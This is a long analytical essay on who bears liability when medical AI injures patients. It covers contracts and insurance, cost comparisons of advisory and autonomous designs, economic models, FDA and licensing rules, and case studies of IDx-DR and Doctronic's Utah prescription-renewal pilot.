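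Contracts can also make it harder for the patient to find out who was responsible. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, warns that the parties may blame one another and may already have agreements that reallocate liability, Medical Brief reports. A hospital that has promised to reimburse the vendor has little reason to help the patient prove that the software was defective, because it would have to pay the vendor's share as well as its own.

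### Insurance

An indemnity is worth only as much as the party behind it can pay. A start-up that promises to cover a $1 million loss may have no money left by the time the patient wins, several years after the injury. Mello and Guha therefore recommend minimum insurance requirements.

The hospital has to check its own insurance too. Professional liability policies commonly exclude liability that the policyholder took on by contract and would not otherwise have had. In the example, the hospital's insurer might cover the $800,000 the hospital owes for its own fault and the radiologist's, but refuse the $200,000 it agreed to pay on the vendor's behalf. The hospital's lawyers may not discover this until after the injury unless they show the insurer the contract before the hospital signs it.

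Some insurers are also wary of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The exclusions may not affect most treatment injuries, which usually fall under a hospital's professional liability policy. But they could leave gaps for incidents that do not look like malpractice, such as a chatbot on the hospital's website giving dangerous advice to someone who is not yet a patient. Insurers could also affect design more directly by charging a hospital less if a radiologist reads every scan. An insurer with good data might instead offer the discount for an autonomous system that makes fewer mistakes.

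### The dispute over agents

Hospitals and AI companies are arguing about who will be responsible for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only giving advice. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and the frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. He says they also disagree about who will control the agents. The health systems he speaks to are deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk tasks, and they fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information.

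Anderson said that in most states the healthcare provider is the liable party when an AI tool contributes to an injury. Patients can also bring claims against the vendor, so this describes whom they find easiest to sue better than it describes the law. But it explains why hospitals want the labs to share the risk. Agreement is harder because each side controls part of the system. A lab may not want to answer for an agent that the hospital has connected to its own records and allowed to order tests, and the hospital may not want to answer for a model that it cannot inspect and that the lab can update after the hospital has tested it. Mello and Guha described hospitals as having a strong bargaining position in 2024, but that may not help much here because few companies build frontier models.

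The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, released a liability framework in October 2026. In announcing it, the AMA called for "clear accountability" to protect patients and support responsible innovation. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the framework gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. In the AMA's view, doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it. The underlying principle, as Tanner describes it, is that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

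Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses are an obstacle to the AMA's plan because, even if the law made a developer pay for a badly designed model, a hold harmless clause could shift the loss back to the hospital, or to a small practice owned by its doctors. Without such clauses, developers would probably raise their prices to cover the risk. Buyers would still gain something, because a developer with an error-prone product would have to charge more than a competitor with a reliable one.

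The AMA has an interest in reducing doctors' liability, and others would increase it. In an earlier interview with Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, objected to principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards that he said would make the doctor solely liable. Cohen was surprised by how much those principles emphasised doctors, and suggested that hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly.

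The AMA had already taken a firmer position on autonomous systems. Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice* reports a policy under which developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and anyone who requires doctors to use an AI system must accept the resulting liability. In October 2026, the AMA published a separate framework for AI agents, under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. The following month, it called for legislation to protect doctors who use AI as intended.

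At least one company has begun to accept some of this risk. Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions in the Utah pilot, has obtained malpractice insurance. Tanner reports Anderson as saying that this might be a sign of more shared liability to come, particularly for semi-autonomous uses. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient can collect from the company, but it does not determine what Doctronic would owe if its system kept renewing a drug that the patient's doctor had been wrong to prescribe.

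## When does liability make an advisory design the cheaper choice for a vendor?

A vendor can usually charge more for autonomous software, because the hospital no longer has to pay radiologists to read every scan. A vendor that chooses an advisory design gives up that extra income, but it can expect to pay a smaller share of the compensation when a missed bleed injures a patient. Its choice depends on how many errors the radiologists catch, how courts divide liability, and how much the hospital would pay to avoid its own share of that liability.

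### A worked comparison

Every figure in this example is invented, and for simplicity we assume that every injured patient sues and wins. A hospital runs the CT software on 10,000 head scans. Working alone, the software misses 20 bleeds that injure patients, and each injury costs $500,000.

In the autonomous version, the vendor pays for all 20 injuries. In the advisory version, radiologists read every scan at a cost of $100 each, $1 million in total. When they miss a bleed that the software also missed, the court assigns 20 percent of the fault to the vendor and 80 percent to the hospital and its radiologists ("the hospital side"), and each side pays only its own share. The table shows two advisory cases, one in which the radiologists trust the software too much and catch only one of its misses, and one in which they catch 12.

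| | Autonomous | Advisory, 1 miss caught | Advisory, 12 misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 20 | 19 | 8 |
| Compensation | $10.0m | $9.5m | $4.0m |
| Radiologists' time | $0 | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| **Total cost** | **$10.0m** | **$10.5m** | **$5.0m** |
| Vendor pays | $10.0m | $1.9m | $0.8m |
| Hospital side pays | $0 | $8.6m | $4.2m |

If the radiologists catch one miss, the advisory design saves the vendor $8.1 million but raises the total cost by $0.5 million. If they catch 12, it saves the vendor $9.2 million and halves the total cost. The radiologists must catch two misses to cover the cost of their time, but the vendor prefers the advisory design even if they catch fewer.

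Most of the vendor's saving comes from sharing liability. Even if the radiologists caught nothing, the vendor would save $8 million, because its share of the compensation would fall from 100 to 20 percent. Catching 12 misses instead of one prevents another $5.5 million of injuries but saves the vendor only $1.1 million. The vendor therefore gains much more from having a radiologist sign each report than from building a screen that helps the radiologist find errors. The advisory design also gives the vendor less reason to improve the software, because fixing an error that the radiologists would overlook saves it $100,000, compared with $500,000 in the autonomous version.

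The advisory design remains cheaper for the vendor under somewhat different splits of liability. If the vendor's share in the one-catch case were 60 percent, the advisory design would save it $4.3 million. If courts also blamed the hospital for leaving scans unread, and made it pay 30 percent of the compensation in the autonomous version, the advisory design would save the vendor $5.1 million. Preemption could change the answer, though. A vendor whose autonomous software had premarket approval might pay little under either design, and it could charge the hospital for the radiologists' time that the autonomous version saves.

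### The bargaining objection

The comparison so far leaves out what the hospital would pay to avoid its own costs. When the radiologists catch one miss, the advisory design costs the hospital side $8.6 million. The autonomous version would remove that entire cost, so the hospital side should be willing to pay up to $8.6 million extra for it. The vendor needs at least $8.1 million extra to cover its added liability. If the hospital side pays $8.3 million extra, it gains $300,000 and the vendor gains $200,000. They would agree on the autonomous version, which has the lower total cost.

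No such deal is possible when the radiologists catch 12 misses, because the hospital side would pay at most $4.2 million and the vendor would want at least $9.2 million. The two sides keep the advisory version, which again has the lower total cost.

Under the Coase theorem, if everyone affected can bargain freely and at no cost, they will choose the arrangement with the lowest combined cost, whoever the law makes liable. On this view, liability law changes the price of medical AI but not whether it defers to a doctor. A hospital that wants autonomous software can pay the vendor to accept the risk, or agree in an indemnification clause to reimburse the vendor for liability losses.

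### Why the deal may fail

In the one-catch case, the two sides have to transfer more than $8 million between them to share a gain of $0.5 million, so fairly small obstacles could prevent the transfer.

Insurance is one of them. A hospital's malpractice insurer pays most of the compensation, so the hospital bears the cost mainly through its premiums. If the insurer charges the same premium whether or not radiologists read the scans, the autonomous version saves the hospital only the $1 million it pays for their time. The insurer would save far more, but it doesn't buy the software. A group of independent radiologists has even less reason to help pay for it, since the software would take away the group's work. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) describe a related difficulty with partly automated cars. When nobody knows in advance how courts will divide liability between the user and the producer,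 insurers cannot tell which of them needs cover, or against what.

Limits on damages can have the same effect. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) notes that many US states limit medical liability by capping damages. Suppose a cap halves the compensation that the hospital side pays in the one-catch case, from $7.6 million to $3.8 million, and leaves patients to bear the rest. Including the radiologists' time, the advisory design then costs the hospital side $4.8 million, which is too little to persuade the vendor to switch.

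This argument works only if the cap does not also protect the vendor, which depends on the wording of each state's law. California's cap, for example, applies to claims against healthcare providers for professional negligence. The developer in *Sampson*, the heart screening case, did not count as a healthcare provider, so a similar vendor would probably fall outside a cap written for providers.

Vendors may also fear a very large loss more than the averages suggest. Radiologists mostly make mistakes one at a time, but a faulty update could cause the same error in a hundred hospitals on the same day. Insurers also have decades of data on radiologists and very little on autonomous software. Suppose they charge the vendor 20 percent more than expected losses, and the hospital side 10 percent more. In the one-catch case, the autonomous version then costs the two sides $12 million, and the advisory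 version about $11.6 million including the radiologists' time. The advisory version is now cheaper for them, although it would still cost more without the insurers' extra charges.

### Patients outside the bargain

The Coase theorem assumes that everyone affected takes part in the bargain. Patients don't take part when a vendor and a hospital negotiate, and leaving them out can lead the two to choose an autonomous design over an advisory one.

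Suppose the radiologists catch 12 misses, but only one injured patient in ten makes a claim. Compensation in the autonomous version falls to $1 million. The advisory version costs $400,000 in compensation and $1 million in radiologists' time. The vendor and the hospital together save $400,000 by choosing autonomy, while 12 more patients suffer injuries totalling $6 million. Unclaimed injuries would favour the advisory design only if patients claimed less often when a radiologist had read the scan. Claim rates may differ in this way in the United States if law firms look for everyone hurt by a particular product, as Morgan & Morgan has done with the TruDi navigation system.

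European vendors have had less to fear from such claims. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. They attribute this partly to the cost of litigation, which rises with the technology's complexity, and expect injured people to pursue the doctor or hospital instead. Bertolini and Riccaboni similarly argue that car owners may not sue the producer after a minor accident because proving a defect would cost too much.

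A vendor with little money also has less reason to choose an advisory design. A start-up with $3 million in assets cannot lose more than $3 million, however many patients its autonomous software injures. In the one-catch case, the advisory design saves it $1.1 million instead of $8.1 million. Even when radiologists catch 12 misses, the vendor and the hospital together pay $3 million for the autonomous version and $5 million for the advisory one. With the autonomous version, the injured patients go without the remaining $7 million unless they can recover it from the hospital. A cautious hospital might refuse the autonomous version because of that risk.

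Hay and Spier, in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, analyse the opposite problem, in which the user is too poor to pay for the harm they cause. They find that users who can afford the full cost should bear it. If users all have the same limited assets, the most efficient rule makes the manufacturer pay whatever the users cannot. Under that rule, a vendor would gain less from sharing the blame with a radiologist who had too little insurance. Hay and Spier add that the rule can distort product safety when users differ in wealth, so leaving all the liability with users may sometimes still be better.

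### Can the price make up for the vendor's smaller share?

The bargaining objection also applies to the quality of advisory software. In the worked example, an error that the radiologists overlook costs the hospital side $400,000 and the vendor $100,000. A hospital that knew this would pay up to $400,000 more for software without the error. The vendor could then gain up to $500,000 by fixing the error, as much as if it were liable for the whole injury.

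*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) develops this argument in a formal model. A manufacturer with no competitors chooses how accurate to make its AI and what to charge. The AI makes a prediction, such as whether a patient has cancer, and the user decides how much effort to spend on a question the AI cannot answer, such as whether this patient would benefit from intensive treatment. The manufacturer and the user can both afford to pay for any harm to others.

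If the user knows how accurate the AI is, the best rule makes the user liable for all damages. The user then takes the right amount of care. The manufacturer pays no damages, but it still invests the right amount in accuracy, because every expected error lowers the price the user will pay.

This result does not hold when users have automation bias, meaning they trust the AI too much. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the user believes it is right 95 percent of the time. The user expects half as many errors as there are, and so has half as much reason to check for them. If the user would believe the AI is 95 percent accurate regardless of its true accuracy, the manufacturer cannot charge more for a better product and will invest too little in improving it. If the user exaggerates the benefit of each improvement, the manufacturer will invest too much.

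Obidzinski and Oytana find that making the manufacturer pay part of the damages sometimes improves matters. However, a user who pays less has less reason to be careful, and the manufacturer may not respond by making the AI more accurate. The AI in their model only advises, so they cannot say whether liability would lead the manufacturer to choose a different degree of autonomy.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, make the opposite assumption, that buyers cannot tell how safe a robot is when they buy it. They propose that a negligent operator or victim should bear the loss, and that the manufacturer should pay when neither was negligent, even if the robot had no defect. The manufacturer would then invest in safety research until the last dollar spent prevented a dollar of injuries. It could recover its remaining liability costs through the robot's price or a fee per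 use, which would discourage operators from using the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues argue that manufacturers can pass costs on to operators much more easily than operators can pass them back.

Which of these assumptions fits medical AI depends on what hospitals know. A hospital that tests the CT software on its own scans can offer more for a version that misses fewer bleeds. A hospital that relies on the vendor's accuracy figures may not know to offer more. So where hospitals don't test, the vendor's smaller share of the damages weakens its reason to improve the software.

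The rule that Guerra and colleagues propose would also give the vendor a reason to collect evidence against the operator. If the vendor could show that radiologists were careless in 15 of the 19 remaining injuries, it would pay for only four, or $2 million. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to build recording systems into their robots for this purpose, and they welcome it because operators who know about the recording will take more care. Under existing law, such records could also hurt the vendor by showing that it knew nobody was really checking. Their model excludes robots that need no human operator, so it does not compare advisory designs with fully autonomous ones.

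### When the maker chooses how much autonomy to build

An earlier model by the same French economists does let the maker choose. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) consider a system such as a partly self-driving car, which handles some situations alone and leaves the rest to its user. As the system handles more situations alone, the user becomes less attentive and causes more harm when they have to act. Their numerical example has three levels of autonomy. Each intervention requires effort from the user, valued at 40, and the maker sets a price low enough for everyone to buy.

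| Autonomy | Chance that the user must act | Harm if the user acts | Development cost | Total expected cost | Maker's profit if the user is liable | Maker's profit if the maker is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 | 7 | 1 |

The maker earns most from low autonomy when the user is liable. If the maker is liable instead, high autonomy earns it the most and has the lowest total cost. Liability therefore pushes the maker towards autonomy, the opposite of what the hypothesis about medical AI predicts.

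Part of the explanation is that Obidzinski and Oytana assume the system is harmless when it works alone. In their model, all the harm comes from inattentive people, so a maker that has to pay for it wants fewer people involved. They also assume the law fixes the maker's share of the damages before the maker chooses a design. The CT vendor, however, can reduce its share from 100 to 20 percent by adding a radiologist.

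If the CT vendor had to pay all the compensation under both designs, it would instead choose the design with the lower total cost. If the radiologists caught one miss, the advisory design would save the vendor $0.5 million, but the hospital would pay up to $1 million to avoid the cost of the radiologists' time, so the two would agree on autonomy. If the radiologists caught 12, the advisory design would save the vendor $6 million, more than the hospital would pay, and the vendor would insist on keeping them. Liability therefore encourages a vendor to keep a human who adds little protection mainly when that person's presence reduces the vendor's share of the damages.

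The 2024 model also shows a drawback of holding the maker liable. A quarter of the users in the example don't realise that they will stop paying attention, so they underestimate the benefits of high autonomy and won't pay much for it. A liable maker can raise its profit from 1 to 2 by increasing the price and selling only to the other users. The unaware users then go without a system that would have made them safer.

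### When doctors' liability changes the software

Liability can also affect a product when the law places all of it on the physician. In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) study a 2024 federal rule that prohibits healthcare providers from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. In their model, a firm earns a fee each time a physician consults its AI. The firm chooses how accurate to make the AI for each of two groups of patients, and accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group because there is less data about them. If the AI is less accurate for that group, the physician faces a penalty for following wrong advice about a disadvantaged patient, but the firm does not.

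The physician chooses between two treatments and consults the AI only when unsure which is better. Suppose, for illustration, that the right treatment is worth 100 to the patient, consulting the AI has a net cost of 5, and the AI is 80 percent accurate for the disadvantaged group. Under Luan and colleagues' formula, a physician who faces no penalty consults the AI when they think the first treatment has a 25 to 75 percent chance of being right. A penalty that the physician values at 50 narrows that range to 35 to 65 percent, so fewer disadvantaged patients benefit from the AI. If the firm responds by raising accuracy to 90 percent, the range widens to 20 to 80 percent.

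These two effects can make AI use for disadvantaged patients fall and then rise as the penalty increases. A small penalty discourages physicians but doesn't change the firm's plans much. With a larger penalty, the firm would lose so much business that it invests in accuracy for the disadvantaged group and eventually switches to a model equally accurate for both groups. This pattern appears only when the firm's fee is in a middle range. If the fee is high, the firm improves its product enough for use to rise from the start, and if it is low, the firm stops offering the unequal model before use recovers.

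Luan and colleagues find that a law requiring AI to be equally accurate for advantaged and disadvantaged groups can leave both groups worse off under some conditions. The firm may comply mainly by making the AI less accurate for the advantaged group, and physicians who earn money from using AI may consult it too often for the disadvantaged group.

Their results support one part of the bargaining objection, since a firm that never pays damages still redesigns its product when liability makes doctors reluctant to use it. But the model assumes that physicians know how accurate the AI is for each group, and it leaves out malpractice. The firm chooses only the AI's accuracy, and the physician always makes the final decision, so the model does not show whether liability would lead a firm to choose an advisory design over an autonomous one.

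### Explanations as a way to move liability

A vendor may be able to reduce its share of the blame further without changing who makes the decision. Wei and colleagues compare an "Oracle", which gives a diagnosis without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains its diagnosis as a doctor would.

A doctor who follows a mistaken Oracle can argue that nothing revealed the mistake, and might share the liability with the manufacturer or escape it, while one who rejects a correct answer is liable alone. If the doctor would pay half the loss in the first case and all of it in the second, agreeing is safer whenever the Oracle is right more than a third of the time. Wei and colleagues regard such agreement as a new form of defensive medicine.

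With the AI Colleague, the doctor is liable for both mistakes, because a careful reader should have noticed the flaw in a bad explanation or the merit of a good one. The manufacturer's liability becomes "to some extent residual", arising mainly when the explanation misrepresents how the system reached its conclusion. Wei and colleagues conclude that once a system is accurate enough to be certified, its manufacturer should care more about explaining its results than about improving them. In the one-catch case, a vendor that used explanations to cut its share from 20 to 5 percent would save about another $1.4 million.

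Wei and colleagues assume these divisions of liability instead of deriving them from court decisions. A jury might not expect a busy doctor to find a subtle flaw in a persuasive explanation. They also assume that better explanations help doctors detect errors, but Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) note that explanations have not been very successful at correcting people's excessive trust in AI. If so, an explanation could shift blame to the doctor without preventing many injuries.

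### What lawyers tell device companies

In a 2020 note, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned device companies that using AI to bypass doctors could mean "losing a learned intermediary defense or becoming liable in malpractice". The firm added that there had been no significant product litigation over AI used only as a physician's tool.

The note shows that lawyers saw a legal advantage in keeping a doctor involved, but not that any company changed its software as a result. Its advice was also about how a company describes its product, so a vendor could follow it without changing the software. Internal design documents comparing the liability costs of the two versions would be much stronger evidence.

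In *Sampson*, the licensing agreement helped the developer. Kaplan and Pallier (2025), both lawyers, cite the case in *Liability Risk For AI In Medical Devices Demands Greater Care* and conclude that vendors need clear agreements about how doctors will use AI.

They also report limits to that protection. In the Cerner case, the Fourth Circuit held that the patient, who had settled with the hospital and the surgeon, did not have to rule out their actions as causes of his injury to hold Cerner liable. In *Sampson*, the Alabama Supreme Court revived the fraud claim against the developer.

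## Do the medical AI products in use fit that prediction?

Most medical AI products on the US market advise a clinician, as the hypothesis predicts. But device regulation, payment rules and licensing law also favour advisory products, and could have produced much the same market without tort law.

### The FDA's exemption for decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria:

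- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a healthcare professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

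A program that warns doctors about drug interactions can meet all four if it shows the evidence behind each warning. The program would lose the exemption if its vendor sold it to patients or let it cancel prescriptions by itself. An advisory design therefore gives the vendor an immediate and certain benefit, whereas a saving on compensation is uncertain and may be years away.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the criteria. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a regulated device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A vendor can therefore suggest a single antibiotic, which the doctor accepts or rejects, instead of giving the doctor a list of five to choose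 from.

The exemption cannot explain the CT software's design, because software that analyses images fails the first criterion however much it defers to a radiologist. The same is true of most AI products that the FDA has authorised. The agency's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by July 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The list does not record whether a person must approve a device's output, so it does not show exactly how many are advisory. It also omits exempt decision support, which is advisory by definition. Few diagnostic products are clearly autonomous, and the best known of these are three systems that detect diabetic eye disease.

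The 510(k) route gives vendors of imaging software a different reason to keep the radiologist involved. A vendor can claim equivalence to many triage products already on sale if its program leaves every scan in the queue, but may have no equivalent product to cite if the program clears normal scans by itself. It would then need De Novo classification or premarket approval, and probably a much larger trial.

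### Payment and licensing

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors to interpret scans and write reports. A hospital that let software report on normal scans would save radiologists' time but could not bill for their interpretation. Medicare has also paid extra for AI that advises doctors. In 2020 it agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 more per patient for using Viz.ai's stroke software, which alerts specialists to suspicious scans.

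Licensing law can rule out an autonomous design. States generally allow only licensed professionals to diagnose disease and prescribe drugs, and federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. A vendor willing to pay damages for every cancer its software missed could still be unable to sell American clinics an autonomous mammogram reader.

Japan has a broader rule of this kind. In 2018 its health ministry stated that AI only assists in diagnosis and treatment, and that the physician makes the final decision and is responsible for it. The ministry based this on Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act, which allows only physicians to practise medicine. Patients in Japan sue doctors far less often than patients in the United States do, so a Japanese vendor's advisory design is weak evidence that it fears lawsuits. A company that sells the same software in both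 countries might also make it advisory everywhere to satisfy the stricter rule.

### How to tell the causes apart

These explanations make different predictions about when vendors would switch to autonomous designs.

| Main reason for advisory designs | Vendors should switch when |
|---|---|
| FDA rules | The FDA authorises an autonomous product that competitors can cite |
| Payment | Insurers pay for results that no doctor has interpreted |
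| Licensing | A state lets software do work reserved for professionals |
| Tort law | Vendors' liability falls while the other rules stay the same |

Diabetic eye screening provides some evidence for the FDA explanation. After the agency authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous system, in 2018, Eyenuk and AEYE Health won 510(k) clearance for similar systems in 2020 and 2022. A billing code for autonomous retinal analysis took effect in 2021, which may also have helped. Tort law had not obviously changed, although the later companies could see that IDx-DR had not led to many lawsuits.

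Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump, which adjusts a patient's background insulin every few minutes, received premarket approval in 2016. Preemption therefore blocks most design and warning claims against the company, so the pump's autonomous design fits the tort explanation. Tandem's Control-IQ also adjusts insulin automatically, but it reached the market in 2019 through De Novo classification, where preemption is much less certain. A simpler explanation for both designs is that no doctor could approve a dose every few minutes.

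A change in European law may soon provide a better test. The revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If vendors in Europe then add human approval steps to autonomous products while device rules stay the same, tort law would be a likely cause.

### An eye test without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and treatment works best before a patient notices symptoms. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic test for this damage without an eye specialist. A staff member with brief training photographs the patient's eyes. The software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

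Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people at ten clinics who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. For 819 of them, the researchers could compare the software's results with the judgments of experts at a reading centre, who used separate, more detailed images of the same eyes. The software flagged 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After adjusting for how they had recruited participants, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent, against targets of 85 and 82.5 percent.

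The software therefore missed 25 people who needed a specialist, and in ordinary use no doctor would have looked at their photographs. The company has accepted this risk. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded it, has said it carries malpractice insurance. In a 2020 article with Danny Tobey and Danton Char, he argued that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for harm from its diagnoses when clinics use it properly and for its approved purpose. A clinic that tested someone outside that purpose would bear the risk itself.

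The AMA took a similar position in June 2019, arguing that developers were best placed to manage the liability. It also wanted them to carry insurance and accept the liability in their agreements with users. A primary care doctor who cannot interpret retinal photographs would have little reason to buy the system without those terms.

IDx-DR contradicts the claim that vendors always keep a clinician in the decision to avoid liability, but it fits the cost comparison better. Suppose each test earns the company $50. One successful $500,000 claim would use up the income from 10,000 tests. At the trial's rates, those tests would miss about 300 patients, so the company can afford to accept liability only if far fewer than one in 300 misses leads to such a claim.

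That is plausible for eye screening. The disease usually develops slowly, and the software tells the people it clears to return in a year. A patient who went blind would have to prove that an earlier referral would have saved their sight. A missed brain bleed can cause severe damage within hours, so the vendor of the CT software has much more to gain from sharing liability.

An advisory version of IDx-DR would also have been less useful. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and the system is meant to reach them during an ordinary clinic visit. The clinic would lose much of that benefit if every result had to wait for a specialist. The primary care doctor could approve the results instead, but that supervision would be mostly nominal.

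### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's Utah pilot comes close to the licensing test in the table. Patients verify their identity, photograph an old prescription label and answer a chatbot's questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. If the system approves, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The fee is $4, according to Medical Economics (2026).

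Practising medicine without a licence is normally unlawful in Utah. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division promised not to take action against the system for 12 months. The agreement left tort law in place, preserving any legal remedy that an injured patient would otherwise have, and Doctronic still went ahead. For this company, at least, the risk of lawsuits was not enough to rule out an autonomous design.

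The system does not start out autonomous, however. The agreement sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- Physicians then review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Doctronic's own version is stricter. Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics report that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The list of drugs attached to the agreement has at least nine classes. If those are the categories, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the system could work alone in all of them.

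The agreement also protects doctors from professional discipline for relying on the AI if they are only the "named prescriber" on a renewal and have no contact with the patient. In the later phases, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never looked at the case, and the state has agreed to this nominal supervision. The protection doesn't cover malpractice suits, so an injured patient could still try to sue the doctor.

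On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because otherwise patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials relied mainly on the fact that the system was not yet autonomous. The pilot was still in its first phase, and a physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Officials added that the company would have to demonstrate consistent safety before the second phase could begin.

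### How the pilot has gone

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026 and describes results from its first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two supported the AI 97 percent of the time. Physicians considered 31 percent of the AI's refusals too cautious.

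Out of 1,000 requests, then, the AI would recommend renewal for 720, and the first physician would agree with about 655 of those. Of the 280 it referred to a physician, the physician would consider about 87 safe to renew. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but it could produce more wrong approvals, which are the errors most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

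These figures come from Doctronic's own physicians. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised Utah in March for having no plans for an independent evaluation. Utah has since started one. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that ten volunteer clinicians are doing the review.

Nonalgorithmic also summarises data that the Utah public radio station KUER published on October 22, 2026. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 cases. The completion rate is hard to compare with the 72 percent approval rate, since many requests may have ended before the AI made a recommendation, for example because the drug was not on the list. At fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, doctors would need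 almost three years to review 2,250, but the agreement can last only two years, including its one permitted extension.

In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026), Jaiswal and colleagues question whether the system has enough information to recognise a difficult case. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found no public evidence that it has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, a patient whose kidneys have started to fail may feel well and answer every question truthfully. The chatbot would then have no basis for referring the patient to a doctor.

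The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that full medical records matter most for long-term conditions, the kind the pilot treats. But it points out that many ordinary renewals also involve little information. Busy clinics approve refill requests in bulk, and pharmacists in Utah can supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. It also cites an estimate that 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement for records could exclude people who would benefit most.

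The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records without requiring it. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for blood thinners and some other drugs. In its memorandum, the office argued that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that, as Nonalgorithmic notes, requires blood tests for safe use.

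### Who would pay for a bad renewal?

Jaiswal and colleagues also argue that automation makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. When a physician renews a drug by mistake, the patient can identify the physician and the physician's licensing board and insurer. In Utah, responsibility could fall on the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state agency, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service.

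With those terms, Doctronic tried to put most of the loss on the patient. According to the state's memorandum, the terms said Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied any doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who paid $4 for a renewal and then had a $500,000 injury would have recovered $200. In May 2026, the office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* now treat the Utah service separately, but still send most disputes to arbitration instead of court.

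A court might not have enforced the earlier terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to let a hospital make patients give up negligence claims as a condition of treatment, partly because people who need care cannot realistically bargain. A Utah court would not have to follow that decision, and Doctronic could argue that its customers can see a doctor instead. But even an unenforceable clause may discourage patients from suing.

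Fortune reports that the company says its malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same legal standard as a doctor. This is hard to reconcile with terms that ruled out malpractice liability. An insurer generally pays only what its customer legally owes, so a disclaimer that defeated a patient's claim would also protect the insurer.

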